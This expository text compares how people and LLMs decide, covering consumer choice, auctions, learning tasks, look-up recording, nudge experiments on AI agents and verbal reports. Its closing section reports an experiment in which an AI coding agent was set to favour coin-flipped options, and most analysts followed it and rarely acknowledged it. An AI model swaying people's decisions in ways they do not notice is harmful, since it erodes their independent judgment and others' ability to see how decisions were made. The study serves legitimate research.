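At the original price, both accounts of the treat cue predict the same choices. Sun and colleagues distinguished them with a regression that, apart from some control variables, has the form

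log-odds of premium = *a* + *bT* + *c* log *r* + *dT* log *r*.

Here *T* is 1 for a treat cue and 0 for a routine one, and *r* is the factor by which the premium price has risen. The coefficient *b* is the constant push, *c* is the effect of price after a routine cue, and the interaction *d* is how much a treat cue changes the effect of price. In the table, *b* = 1 and *c* = −2, while *d* is 0 for the constant push and 1 for the lower weight on price. In a second regression, *r* is the ratio of premium to standard quality, and a positive *d* means that quality matters more after a treat cue. The theory predicts a positive *d* in both regressions.

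Sun and colleagues could run these regressions for ten of the models, which gives 50 combinations of a model and a pair of cues. Both interactions had the predicted sign in 26% of the combinations, one did in 62%, and neither did in 12%. If each sign depended on a coin toss, we would expect 25%, 50% and 25%. Every model avoided higher prices and preferred better quality after both kinds of cue, so the models weren't choosing at random. The cues changed how strongly price and quality affected the models' choices, but in no consistent direction.

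This test is somewhat stricter than the theory, which predicts only that quality gains weight relative to price. As with reward sensitivity at the slot machines, we can't estimate each weight separately from choices, only the weight multiplied by the player's consistency. Suppose a treat cue also makes a model less consistent, so that the effect of price falls by half and the effect of quality by a quarter. The weight of quality relative to price rises by half, as the theory predicts, but the model fails the test on quality because the effect of quality fell. Some of the 62% may be cases like this.

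Sun and colleagues infer that LLMs and people have different decision mechanisms, to the extent that the theory describes people accurately. Earlier studies link treats and routine purchases to differences in how much people care about price, but no people answered the questions in this study. If human shoppers also failed to shift their weights on these questions, the results would count against the theory without showing any difference between people and LLMs. The obvious next step is to give people a sample of the same questions.

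The theory's account of how shoppers categorise a purchase did better. When eight example questions preceded a neutral one, models chose the premium product 49% of the time if all the examples had routine cues and 74% if all had treat cues. Cues also had the largest effect on products that are neither obvious treats nor obvious necessities. This second result could occur even if cues always changed the log-odds of a choice by the same amount, provided that choice rates for obvious treats and obvious necessities were far from 50%, because a change that raises a rate of 50% to 73% raises one of 95% only to 98%. But Sun and colleagues found that cues also changed the log-odds more when a model was undecided without a cue. This counts against a constant effect, though they say other theories may make the same predictions as theirs.

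Written reasoning made little consistent difference. With reasoning switched on, all four Qwen 3 models showed the predicted change in both weights for one pair of cues, which were almost an instruction to focus on enjoyment or on practicalities. Results for the other cues varied by model.

### Auctions and stock ordering

In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) used data from 40 people who had played the seller in 60 second-price auctions and gave the same task to three LLMs. In these auctions, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The seller can set a reserve, a minimum price that the winner pays if the second-highest bid is lower. If nobody bids that much, the seller earns nothing.

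| Seller | Profit per auction | Average reserve | Standard deviation of reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32.8 | 27.3 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4o | 33.0 | 16.1 | 11.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.5 | 23.4 | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.1 | 18.2 | 8.2 |

The profits are close together because this task has a fairly flat maximum. For one of the study's two distributions of bidders' values, the best reserve is about 42, but a seller who sets no reserve loses only about 12% of the maximum profit, averaged over the four group sizes.

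Changing the number of bidders (1, 4, 7 or 10) is a useful test because in theory it shouldn't affect the reserve. Raising the reserve slightly helps if exactly one bidder values the item above it, and hurts if the highest value falls just short of the new reserve. In both cases, all the other bidders value the item below the reserve, so their number changes the expected gain and loss by the same proportion. People nevertheless set higher reserves when there were more bidders, reaching nearly 40 with ten. The LLMs set higher reserves with four bidders than with one, but their reserves then levelled off at 20 to 26. People and LLMs with almost the same profit therefore responded differently to the number of bidders.

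Feng and colleagues' description of the LLMs' strategies as more rational than people's is hard to accept for GPT-4o, which set an average reserve of about 2 when there was only one bidder. With no second bid, the winner pays only the reserve. For the distribution above, a reserve of 2 earns about 1.5 on average, compared with 10.5 for a reserve of 42.

When Feng and colleagues showed GPT-4o the first 30 auctions of a human seller and asked it to continue, its choices became much more humanlike. Its average reserve was 27.1, and its reserves rose with the number of bidders about as strongly as people's did. But the match was about equally good when the researchers shuffled the order of the 30 auctions. If a seller adjusts the reserve after each result, the sequence of reserves makes sense only in its original order. GPT-4o was probably reproducing the overall pattern of the seller's reserves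 without the process that produced them.

In the second task, players ordered newspapers before knowing the day's demand, which was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. An extra paper is worth ordering as long as its price times the probability of selling it exceeds its cost. If papers sell for $4 and cost $1, the player should order about 225, because the chance of selling any further paper is below 1/4. If they cost $3, the player should order about 75. The previous day's demand is irrelevant to the right order. Earlier research found that people order too many papers when the profit margin is low and adjust their orders toward recent demand. In Feng and colleagues' study, the price and cost varied from round to round, and the LLMs' orders stayed near the optimum while people's fluctuated widely.

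### The two-step task

Even a carefully designed change can prove ambiguous, as happened with a popular task in human learning research. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) had 17 people choose between two symbols about 200 times each. One symbol led to, say, a blue screen 70% of the time and a green screen otherwise, and the other symbol did the reverse. On each screen, people chose again between two options, whose chances of paying money changed slowly.

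Suppose a player picks the "blue" symbol, lands on the green screen by chance and wins. A model-free learner, which repeats whatever choice won, will tend to pick the blue symbol again. A model-based learner, which plans with a model of the task, will tend to switch, because the green symbol leads to the green screen more often. A win therefore makes the model-based learner more likely to repeat its choice after a common transition and less likely to after a rare one. This is an interaction like the one in the product study.

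People's choices showed both patterns. Winning made them more likely to repeat a choice overall, but this effect also depended on the type of transition. In a model that combined the two kinds of learning, the median person gave 61% of the weight to model-free values and 39% to model-based ones.

The payoff could not have shown whether a learner was planning. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated a model-free learner and a planner, each with its best settings. The model-free learner was rewarded on 55.8% of trials and the planner on 55.7%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found no benefit from planning in its simulations. This is a problem for animal studies, since animals may not bother with a demanding strategy that earns nothing extra.

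Akam and colleagues therefore studied a simplified version with one option per screen. Common transitions happened 80% of the time. One screen gave a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and these probabilities occasionally swapped. The planner now won 64.9% of the time and the model-free learner 59.4%. But the model-free learner also showed the interaction that was supposed to identify planning, even though it did not use the transitions.

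The learner's preferences before the trial explain this result. A success rate of 59.4% implies that it picked the better symbol about 76% of the time. If it wins after a common transition, the chance that it picked the better symbol is 93%. If it wins after a rare transition, the chance is only 44%, because the better symbol has then led to the worse screen, where wins are less likely. The learner tends to have a stronger preference when it picks the better symbol, so it repeats those choices more often, whatever the transition. Adding a regression term for whether the learner picked the better symbol corrects this error.

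The correction doesn't exclude every strategy that resembles planning. Akam and colleagues describe one player who learns fixed rules such as "after a win on blue, choose the blue symbol", and another who infers which screen is currently better and has a habitual response for each case. Neither looks ahead, but both produce the planner's pattern and earn more than the simple model-free learner, so a well-practised player has a reason to adopt these strategies. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) also shows that small changes in the design can substantially alter the behaviour expected from each strategy. Researchers who modify a task therefore need to simulate the rival strategies again on the new version.

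The problem with prior preferences does not undermine Daw and colleagues' result, because the model-free learner showed no interaction in simulations of the original task. Fixed rules could still explain the result in principle, especially after long practice, although people who had been told how the task worked had less need of them. The experiment in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* makes such rules unreliable by occasionally reversing which screen each choice usually leads to. After a reversal, the rule "after a win on blue, choose the blue symbol" usually leads to the green screen, but a planner can update its model of the task and carry on planning.

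### Familiar experiments and irrelevant wording

LLMs present a further difficulty because their training data may include descriptions of the experiment. Accounts of the St. Petersburg game usually mention that people pay little to play, so an LLM that bids $10 may be reproducing what those accounts describe. Huang and colleagues list learned conventions about reasonable answers as a possible cause of the low bids. Prior exposure to an experiment can make an LLM look more human than it is, much as leaked benchmark answers make it look more capable.

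Changing the task helps only if the new version is less familiar. Shortened St. Petersburg games also appear in the literature, so a model could have recalled an answer to one. But a 20-toss game that pays nothing for 20 tails is worth $20, so bids of $21 suggest that the models worked from the particular rule in the prompt.

Sun and colleagues wrote new product descriptions without brand names but took their treat cues from published consumer research. An LLM might have learned from such texts that people spend more freely on treats without learning exactly how their sensitivity to price and quality changes. It would then match people's choices but not the predicted shifts in the weight given to each attribute, which is roughly what Sun and colleagues found. This explanation is untested, and one result doesn't fit it well. Paying with a gift card had the smallest effect of the five treat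 cues, although similar changes have substantial effects on people.

Irrelevant changes in wording can also affect an LLM's choices. Sun and colleagues cite evidence that LLMs respond to such changes in syntax, and they guarded against some of these effects by presenting each pair of products in both orders and matching the length of the descriptions. Huang and colleagues found that adding "Imagine you are a human" to the prompt, which doesn't change the game, altered the bid in 54 of 140 comparisons at temperature 0. In 22 of those the bid went up, although people are known for bidding low.

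Running the same prompt 10 or 30 times, as Huang and colleagues did, measures how much a model's bids vary under one wording, but not how much the wording affects them. To measure the effect of wording, a researcher could rewrite the original game without changing its structure, perhaps by replacing the coin with a die on which odd numbers count as heads. If bids change as much between the coin and the die as between the nurse and the IT manager, the difference between the jobs is little evidence that the model responds to occupation. Wording is a less plausible explanation for the bids of $21, because unfamiliar phrasing alone would be unlikely to produce bids that exactly match the expected payoff.

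## Recording what people and agents look at before choosing

Changing a task shows how choices respond, but not the steps before each choice. Recording which information a player looks at, in what order and for how long, can reveal some of those steps. The standard tool is Mouselab, a computer program that covers every cell of a table and uncovers a cell only while the player points at it or after a click. Eye tracking collects similar data by using a camera to follow the player's gaze across a table with every cell visible.

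Response time, which Banavar and Bansak used to check their labels, is easier to collect than a list of look-ups, but it is only one number per choice. A slow choice may come from many quick steps, a few slow ones, or hesitation between two almost equally good options. A list of look-ups can separate some of these cases.

### Search by option and by attribute

Suppose the phone shop covers all nine ratings of phones A, B and C. Ruth, who adds up the ratings, opens the price, battery and camera cells of phone A, then those of B, then those of C. Karl opens the three price cells and stops. Ruth searches by option and Karl by attribute. Researchers often summarise the difference in an index,

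(*o* − *a*)/(*o* + *a*),

where *o* counts moves to another attribute of the same option and *a* counts moves to the same attribute of another option. Ruth makes six moves of the first kind and none of the second, so her index is 1. (Her two jumps from the camera of one phone to the price of the next count as neither.) Karl makes two moves of the second kind, so his index is −1.

The index expected from random search depends on the numbers of options and attributes, so zero does not always indicate random search. In a table with three phones and three features, a random next cell is equally likely to share the phone or the feature, so the expected index is about zero. With five options and two attributes, each cell shares its option with one other cell and its attribute with four, so random search gives about (1 − 4)/(1 + 4) = −0.6. The researcher therefore has to compare a player's index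 with the random baseline for that table.

Recording look-ups can distinguish strategies that always lead to the same choice. When phones only pass or fail on each feature, a shopper who adds up weights of 4, 2 and 1 always buys the same phone as a shopper who uses take-the-best. Suppose two phones differ on price, the most important feature. The shopper using take-the-best opens the two price cells and buys, while the one who adds up all the weights opens six cells. Look-ups no longer distinguish them if the second shopper notices that 4 exceeds 2 + 1 and also stops after the prices.

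The direction of search is a weaker clue than its extent. A shopper can also go feature by feature, keeping a running total of how far X is ahead of Y. If that shopper always opens X before Y, the index is −1, the same as for take-the-best, and only the number of opened cells shows that the shopper considered everything.

### Looking ahead in a bargaining game

Two players have $5.00 to divide. The first makes an offer. If the second refuses, the amount shrinks to $2.50 and the second makes an offer. If the first refuses that, $1.25 remains and the first makes a final offer. Backward induction solves the game from the end. In the last round, the first player can keep almost all of the $1.25, because refusing would leave the second with nothing. So in the second round, the second player must offer about $1.25 and can keep the other $1.25. In the first round, then, an offer of $1.25 is enough,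 and the first player keeps $3.75. In *Cognition and framing in sequential bargaining for gains and losses*, Camerer and Johnson (1993) derive this equilibrium for players who care only about money.

Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002), in *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, found that people offered $2.11 on average, much more than the equilibrium offer. Someone who worked out the equilibrium but wanted to be fair could make that offer, and so could someone who saw $5.00 and offered a little less than half without thinking about the later rounds. Only the player who worked out the equilibrium needs to know the later amounts.

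Johnson and colleagues covered the three amounts with Mouselab boxes. *Look-Ups as the Windows of the Strategic Soul* (Crawford, 2006), a review of such experiments, reports that 19% of the players never opened the second-round box and 10% never opened the third. Players spent 60–75% of their looking time on the first amount, 20–30% on the second and only 5–10% on the third. They mostly moved forwards through the rounds, whereas backward induction starts from the last one. The looking times are weaker evidence than the unopened boxes, because the amounts changed only slightly between games, so a player who had opened the later boxes before could roughly guess their contents.

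The same study also had people play against a "robot", a program they knew would follow the equilibrium, which gave them little reason to be fair. The average offer fell to $1.84, and after instruction in backward induction it fell to $1.22. Offers to human opponents had averaged 86 cents above the equilibrium of $1.25. Playing a robot removed 27 cents of that excess, and instruction removed the rest. Johnson and colleagues conclude that limited computation explains most of the excess and fairness some of it. The split is approximate, because playing a robot also removes any doubt about how the other player reasons.

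Johnson and colleagues also taught some players backward induction, but not how to search, and these players' look-ups then came close to the predicted backward order. This resembles a recovery test of the method, since the researchers knew which process the players were trying to carry out. When trained players bargained with untrained ones, Johnson and colleagues found offers of about $1.68, roughly halfway between the equilibrium and $2.11. Untrained players who looked more at the later amounts tended to make offers closer to the equilibrium, but Crawford describes the correlation as weak.

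Two assumptions connect look-ups with reasoning in these experiments. The first, which Crawford calls Occurrence, is that a player whose decision rule depends on a hidden number must have opened it. The second, Adjacency, is that players open numbers one after another when they need to compare or combine them. Occurrence is hard to dispute. Brocas, Carrillo and colleagues (2009) relied on similar reasoning in *Measuring attention and strategic behavior in games with private information*, where they found that players often never looked at payoffs they would have needed for an equilibrium choice. Adjacency can fail, because a player could open the boxes in any order, memorise the numbers and then reason from memory. Crawford defends it on the empirical grounds that most people reopen boxes instead of relying on memory.

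### Payoff tables with covered cells

In the bargaining game, players can search forwards or backwards but in few other ways. Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta (2001), in *Cognition and Behavior in Normal-Form Games*, therefore recorded look-ups in games where two players choose at the same time and a table gives both players' payoffs. The made-up example below shows the problem they faced. The first number in each cell is the player's payoff and the second is the partner's.

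| | Partner plays Left | Partner plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays Up | 60, 10 | 20, 50 |
| Player plays Down | 30, 15 | 40, 20 |

At least four rules are possible here. An Optimistic player plays Up for the largest payoff, 60. A Naive player treats Left and Right as equally likely and also plays Up, which averages 40 against 35 for Down. An L2 player expects a Naive partner, who would play Right, and so plays Down for 40. A D1 player rules out Left, because Right pays the partner more whatever the player does, and also plays Down. Choices can distinguish the first two rules from the last two, but not the rules within each pair.

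Look-ups give more information about which decision rule a player uses. Optimistic and Naive players don't need the partner's payoffs, but L2 and D1 players do. A Naive player also has to compare the payoffs of Up and Down systematically, while an Optimistic player can look for the largest number in any order. L2 and D1 players need to make different comparisons among the partner's payoffs.

The experiment used 18 games with 8 to 16 covered payoffs each. Players had a new partner every time and got no feedback, so they had little chance to learn. Costa-Gomes and colleagues then estimated how common each of nine rules was. From choices alone, the most common were L2, D1 and a group that could be either Naive or Optimistic, and over 70% of players appeared to be predicting their partner's choice from the partner's payoffs. When the researchers included which payoffs players had looked at, they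 estimated that Naive and L2 each accounted for nearly half of the players, so only about half were predicting their partner's choice. Optimistic's estimated share fell because almost any search fits it, and D1's fell because players' searches fitted it badly, although its choices were often the same as L2's.

The size of the shift depends on how much one trusts the model of search, so Costa-Gomes and colleagues give ranges of 65–90% for the combined share of Naive and L2 and 0–20% for D1. They also trained and paid a separate group to find equilibria, to see what equilibrium players' look-ups would be like.

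Crawford discusses an objection to this whole approach from the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who hold that economic theory is about decisions, so only decisions can test it. He replies that researchers who fit a model to choices alone may infer the wrong cause, such as a taste for fairness when players misjudged their opponents. The model will then predict well in a different game only by coincidence. Pylyshyn's Morse code example illustrates the same weakness. Crawford's reply is persuasive even for a reader who cares only about predicting decisions.

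### Hidden prizes and paid reveals

The most detailed comparison of search by people and LLMs uses a task that Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths designed for people. The player sees a table whose columns are baskets and whose rows are prizes. Each prize has a stated point value, and these values always add up to 30. Each cell shows how many of that prize the basket contains, from 0 to 10, but starts out covered. The player can reveal cells, usually for 2 points each, and then picks a basket. The payoff is the basket's total value minus the points deducted for reveals.

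Suppose there are five baskets and two kinds of prize, worth 25 and 5 points. Each basket contains 5 of each prize on average, so a basket picked blindly is worth 30 × 5 = 150 points on average. Revealing the whole row for the 25-point prize loses the player 10 points. If the fullest basket contains 7 of that prize, it is worth 25 × 7 + 5 × 5 = 200 points on average, or 190 after the reveals. Finding a 7 in the other row would raise the basket's value only to 160, or 150 after the reveals. Good players look at valuable prizes first and stop early. The best possible strategy averages about 184 points.

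Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, gave a text version of the task to 14 LLMs, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and compared the results with Callaway and colleagues' human data on matching trials. The LLMs saw a question mark in each covered cell and could call one function to reveal a cell and another to pick a basket. In most experiments, half of the trials contained a nudge, a feature of how the options are presented that steers choices without removing any option.

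In ordinary trials of the first experiment, people averaged 161 points and GPT-4o 163. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 146 and GPT-4o Mini 143, both slightly below blind choice. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored low because it rarely revealed anything and so chose almost blindly. GPT-4o Mini scored low because it often revealed entire rows or columns, and the points deducted for this, up to 50 for all 25 cells of the largest table, cancelled out the benefit of the extra information.

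Cherep and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance *D* to compare how much people and models searched. *D* is the largest difference, across all numbers of cells, between the share of trials in which people revealed at most that many cells and the share in which the model did. If people reveal at most three cells on 40% of trials and a model does so on 90%, *D* is at least 0.5. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The models differed significantly from people in nearly all comparisons, with *D* between 0.27 and 0.98.

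Two groups of people would not match perfectly either, so Cherep and colleagues repeatedly split the human participants into halves and calculated *D* between the halves. The range of those values serves as a benchmark. A model whose distance from people falls within this range differs from them in number of reveals no more than two groups of people differ from each other.

A model can have a small *D* and still search differently from people, because *D* ignores which cells the player reveals. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), an earlier version of the study with eight models, reported that Claude 3 Haiku's distance from people was only 0.19 in the ordinary trials of one experiment. That difference was not significant, yet the model earned significantly less than people did. The 2026 study found that this model favoured the leftmost columns or diagonals,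 which does not help it find valuable prizes.

### Defaults

In half of the trials of the first experiment, the player could accept a default basket at the start or decline it and keep playing. The default was the basket with the most prizes, regardless of their value. People chose that basket in 51% of trials without a default and 88% of trials with one. The table also shows the payoffs, with those for default trials taken from the earlier version.

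| Player | Points without default | Points with default | Chose the default when offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 161 | 174.9 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 163 | 179.5 | 100% |
| o3-mini | 159 | 179.5 | 100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 179.5 | 100% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 143 | 179.5 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 160 | 175.6 | about 90% |

Four models have the same payoff because they took the default basket every time. Their payoff is therefore the value of the defaults and doesn't show how well any of them can search. Without the default, they were up to 20 points apart.

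Gemini 1.5 Pro always declined the default at the start, kept playing, and then usually picked that basket anyway. Its payoff in this table is almost the same as people's, and it chose the default at a similar rate, so an observer who saw only the final choices would have called it the most humanlike of the five models.

Cherep and colleagues describe the perfect acceptance rates as near-automatic compliance, which seems accurate. But accepting every default was not a mistake in these trials, since it earned slightly more than people did. It would be a mistake if somebody else chose the defaults. These models differ from people more in how often they accept defaults than in how well they judge when to accept them. In the earlier version, people accepted defaults at the start equally often whether or not the default was the best basket.

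### Suggestions and cheap information

In a second experiment, the game suggested a random basket, either at the start or after the player had provisionally chosen one, and revealed its fullest cell for free. Sensible players should accept some suggestions and ignore others, depending on what the prize in that cell is worth. If the basket contains 8 of a prize worth 19 points, it is worth at least 152 points, which is more than an unseen basket is worth on average. The suggestion is worth very little if the cell shows 8 of a prize worth one point.

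People accepted 35% of early suggestions and 25% of late ones, although a suggestion's timing does not change what the basket contains. Eight of the 14 models accepted significantly more of the early ones. Many models accepted 42–77% of the late ones, but o3-mini accepted only 7%, despite having accepted more early suggestions than people did.

This time, following the suggestions lowered earnings. Without suggestions, GPT-4o and people both averaged 171 points. With early suggestions, people still earned about as much, but every model, including GPT-4o, averaged less than 160. The nudge thus served as a perturbation test, revealing a difference between GPT-4o and people that their equal payoffs had hidden.

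The third experiment deducted 1 point instead of 3 for each cell revealed in one random row. People started in that row 94% of the time when it held the most valuable prize and 57% of the time when it did not. In the latter case, GPT-4o started there 83% of the time, GPT-5 Mini 95% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 100%.

Starting with the row that takes fewer points to reveal can be reasonable, although Cherep and colleagues call this second case suboptimal. Suppose that row is for a 13-point prize and the best prize is worth 16. A player who plans to reveal one row of five cells spends 5 points on the 13-point prize's row or 15 on the best prize's row. If the fullest basket in a row holds *m* of its prize, the gain over blind choice is 13(*m* − 5) − 5 for the first row and 16(*m* − 5) − 15 for the other. The best prize's row is better only if *m* is above about 8.3. Starting with the other row is a clear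 mistake when its prize is worth almost nothing, but because it can be reasonable in other cases, the overall rates exaggerate how often models were wrong.

A fourth experiment made no recommendation but revealed six cells for free at the start. Three were always chosen at random. Depending on the condition, the other three were also random, had extreme contents, or were selected as most useful by a model of human search. People's average payoff rose from 163 to 170 to 175 across these conditions, and GPT-5's rose from 172 to 177 to 180. GPT-4o Mini's stayed between about 130 and 138. Better information did not help it, which suggests that its heavy searching in the other trials also did little to improve its choices.

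### Process gaps and payoff gaps

Cherep and colleagues plotted each model's difference from people in payoff against its difference in process, using Cohen's *d* for both. They measured process in two ways, by response to nudges and by search. The process difference was often larger than the payoff difference, which supports their warning that payoffs alone can make a model look more humanlike than it is.

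The sizes of the differences in payoffs and reveals should be compared carefully because random prizes make payoffs noisy. Suppose a model's average payoff differs from people's by 10 points with a standard deviation of 40, and its average number of reveals differs by 3 with a standard deviation of 3. The standardized differences (*d*) are 0.25 and 1, but without a common scale we can't conclude that three reveals matter four times as much as 10 points. Individual cases, such as identical payoffs from models that never declined a default, are better evidence than the plot.

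### Stronger models and more reasoning

Some of the newer models responded to the nudges much as people did. GPT-5, o3 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did not differ significantly from people in their responses to defaults, suggestions or cheap rows. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched people on defaults and suggestions but started with the less useful cheap row 86% of the time. These models also earned about as much as people or slightly more. So not all LLMs are hypersensitive to nudges. As with payoffs, the lack of a significant difference doesn't establish that the rates are equal. Models and people could also respond similarly to a cue but search differently.

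Reasoning effort, the setting for how much reasoning a model writes before acting, accounted for part of the improvement. With minimal effort, GPT-5 chose the default 99% of the time and accepted 64% of early suggestions. At medium effort, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet all chose the default less often than people did, and early and late suggestions had more similar effects. More effort made GPT-5 less likely to start with a less useful cheap row, but made Gemini 2.5 Pro more likely to do so. Asking the models in the main experiments to reason step by step, or showing them 12 games played by people, did not remove the hypersensitivity.

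Even at low reasoning effort, GPT-5 used about 200 to 500 reasoning tokens (words or parts of words) per step, and a default trial takes 1 to 12 steps. Cherep and colleagues estimate that, compared with minimal effort, default trials cost nearly 30 times as much at low effort and over 100 times as much at medium effort.

A later study suggests that reasoning doesn't protect agents against every kind of nudge. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) had 3,600 agents shop in a simulated grocery store, using six models that included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. High reasoning effort made agents less susceptible to defaults, mainly in the providers' flagship models, but more susceptible to social cues, mainly in their smaller models.

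The basket task is also far simpler than most real shopping. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested 17 models in a realistic web shop. Short messages such as a best-seller label moved the choices of 30 people by about 10 percentage points on average. The models generally responded more strongly than people to these messages, and to prices and ratings. These results are about choices, so they don't show whether the models would also search differently from people in such a shop.

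### Limits of look-up records

An unopened cell is good evidence that the player didn't use its contents, but opening a cell is only weak evidence of use. Ruth might open a phone's camera rating out of curiosity and then buy the cheapest phone. To find out whether an opened cell matters, the researcher has to change its contents and see whether the choice changes. The time a cell stays open doesn't prove use either. Crawford mentions players who left a box open while staring out of the window. Eye tracking would show that they had looked away, but a person can also look at a number without thinking about it.

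Covering the cells may change how people decide. Someone who would glance over an open table may not bother to click through a covered one, and would then seem to follow a simpler strategy than usual. Costa-Gomes and colleagues checked for this with a group who saw all the payoffs, and Crawford reports that covering the numbers did not significantly affect decisions in their study or in similar ones. The basket task also deducts points for each reveal. A player who stops after three cells at 2 points each might look at the whole table if there were no deduction, so the record shows only how much players search at a given deduction.

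An LLM that receives a whole table in its prompt takes in all the cells together, so it leaves no external record like a person's gaze moving from cell to cell. Cherep and colleagues made models request each cell to create a search that could be recorded. These requests show which information an agent chooses to look at, which matters for agents that browse websites. But the same model may combine the information differently when it gets the full table at once.

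A researcher also can't treat an LLM's delay or token count as a response time. Sternberg could compare times because each extra item on the list added work for the same person under the same conditions. An LLM's delay also depends on the hardware and on how many other users it is serving. For prompts of the same length, a standard LLM does roughly the same amount of computation per token, so a one-word answer to a hard question need not take longer than one to an easy question. Token counts do vary with the problem when a model reasons in writing, but they also depend on the developer's settings. In the basket study, Gemini 2.5 Pro's medium setting was 1,024 tokens, which was the minimum budget for Claude 4.5 Sonnet's extended reasoning. A person can save time by accepting a default at once, but a default gave Gemini more to write about, and its costs were about three times as high as without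 one.

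## Verbal reports and written reasoning as evidence

A record of look-ups shows which cells a player opened, but not how the player used the contents. To find out, a researcher could ask. Suppose Karl thinks aloud while shopping for a phone and says, "Three hundred, four hundred, five hundred, the first one." A week later, the researcher asks why he bought phone A, and he answers that the battery was good for the price. The two reports suggest different strategies, and there is good reason to believe the first.

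Ericsson and Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people can report whatever they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory at that moment. Saying it aloud may slow them down but should not change the sequence of their thoughts. Explaining a choice also requires finding a reason for it, and people who explain it later may fill gaps in memory with guesses. Fox, Ericsson and Best pooled 94 studies in 2011 and found that thinking aloud had no reliable effect on how well people performed. People who had to describe or explain their thinking did better than people who worked in silence, so explaining probably changed how they worked.

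Think-aloud reports are incomplete, since people can't report steps they don't attend to. So Karl's failure to mention the cameras is weaker evidence that he ignored them than an unopened camera cell would be.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. A person can be unaware of something that influenced a response, of the response itself, or of the link between the two. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their responses mostly by judging which causes would be plausible. In their best-known example, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pair on the far right was chosen by 40% of shoppers, and the pair on the far left by only 12%. None mentioned position when they gave their reasons.

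*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who cite this case are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper who says that the last pair felt softest may be describing the feeling accurately and be wrong only about its cause. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to know what caused the choice.

### Choice blindness

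The stocking totals show that position affected choices, but they don't identify which shoppers it affected, since some might have picked the same pair anywhere in the row. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested individual explanations in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the participant had rejected. The participant then explained the choice while looking at the rejected face.

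Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including every form of detection, even suspicions revealed in a later interview, the total was no more than 26%. Participants with unlimited viewing time noticed more swaps than those with a time limit, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference.

Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found them as detailed, emotional and confident as the others. Some participants cited features that only the substituted face had, so those features can't have been why they chose the original. Others described the face they had originally picked, so some explanations still reflected the real choice.

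Participants may have noticed more swaps than they were willing to admit, out of politeness, but Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards gave evidence against this. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, found the same effect with jams and teas. People detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and at most half even when the two jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

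These experiments show that confidence and detail are poor guides to whether an explanation is true, though they don't show that ordinary explanations are false. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people usually invent their reasons, but a person explaining why they chose a face that wasn't swapped may well be naming the features that attracted them.

### An influence missing from experts' explanations

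Judging faces is a quick task with little at stake, and people might explain professional decisions more accurately. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a study that the AI company Anthropic published in October 2026. Fifty analysts who specialise in estimating cause and effect from data each worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming, to evaluate an advisory programme for farms and recommend what to do with it. The work included four analytical decisions, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The analysts didn't know about the coin.

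Analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time. According to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a news report on the study, the rate ranged from 81% to 92% across the four decisions. Analysts who had already stated a view switched 60% of the time when the agent opposed it and 6% when the agent agreed. When analysts later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

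The coin flips reveal the influence because they have no connection to an analyst's training, opinions or data. Without any influence, the analysts' choices should match the coin half of the time. Suppose that in a share *f* of decisions the analyst follows the agent whichever way it leans, and that in the rest the agent makes no difference. The expected rate of agreement is then

*f* + (1 − *f*)/2.

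Setting this to 86% gives *f* = 72%, matching the 72-percentage-point effect that Herdağdelen and colleagues report. Assuming that nobody chose an option because the agent opposed it, about seven in ten decisions would have been different if the coin had landed the other way.

The coin flips can't be used to identify which decisions depended on the agent's lean. In the 28% that didn't, half of the choices matched the lean by chance, so the agent had no effect on about one in six of all the matching choices. An analyst who says "I would have done that anyway" may therefore be right, but that can't be true of the whole group.

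Leaving out the agent is also different from giving a false reason. The analysts had to justify their choices, which professionals usually do by citing arguments rather than saying where they heard them. If the agent's argument persuaded an analyst, repeating it is honest. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* similarly objects that following a sound argument doesn't mean giving up independence. Even so, a reader of the justifications would have misunderstood how the analysts decided. If an analyst had weighed both options equally, the choice would probably not have depended so heavily on a coin flip.

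The size of the effect may differ in ordinary work, because the experimenters deliberately strengthened the agent's leans and both options were always reasonable. The effect on the final recommendation was smaller and less certain, at 17 percentage points (*p* = 0.069).

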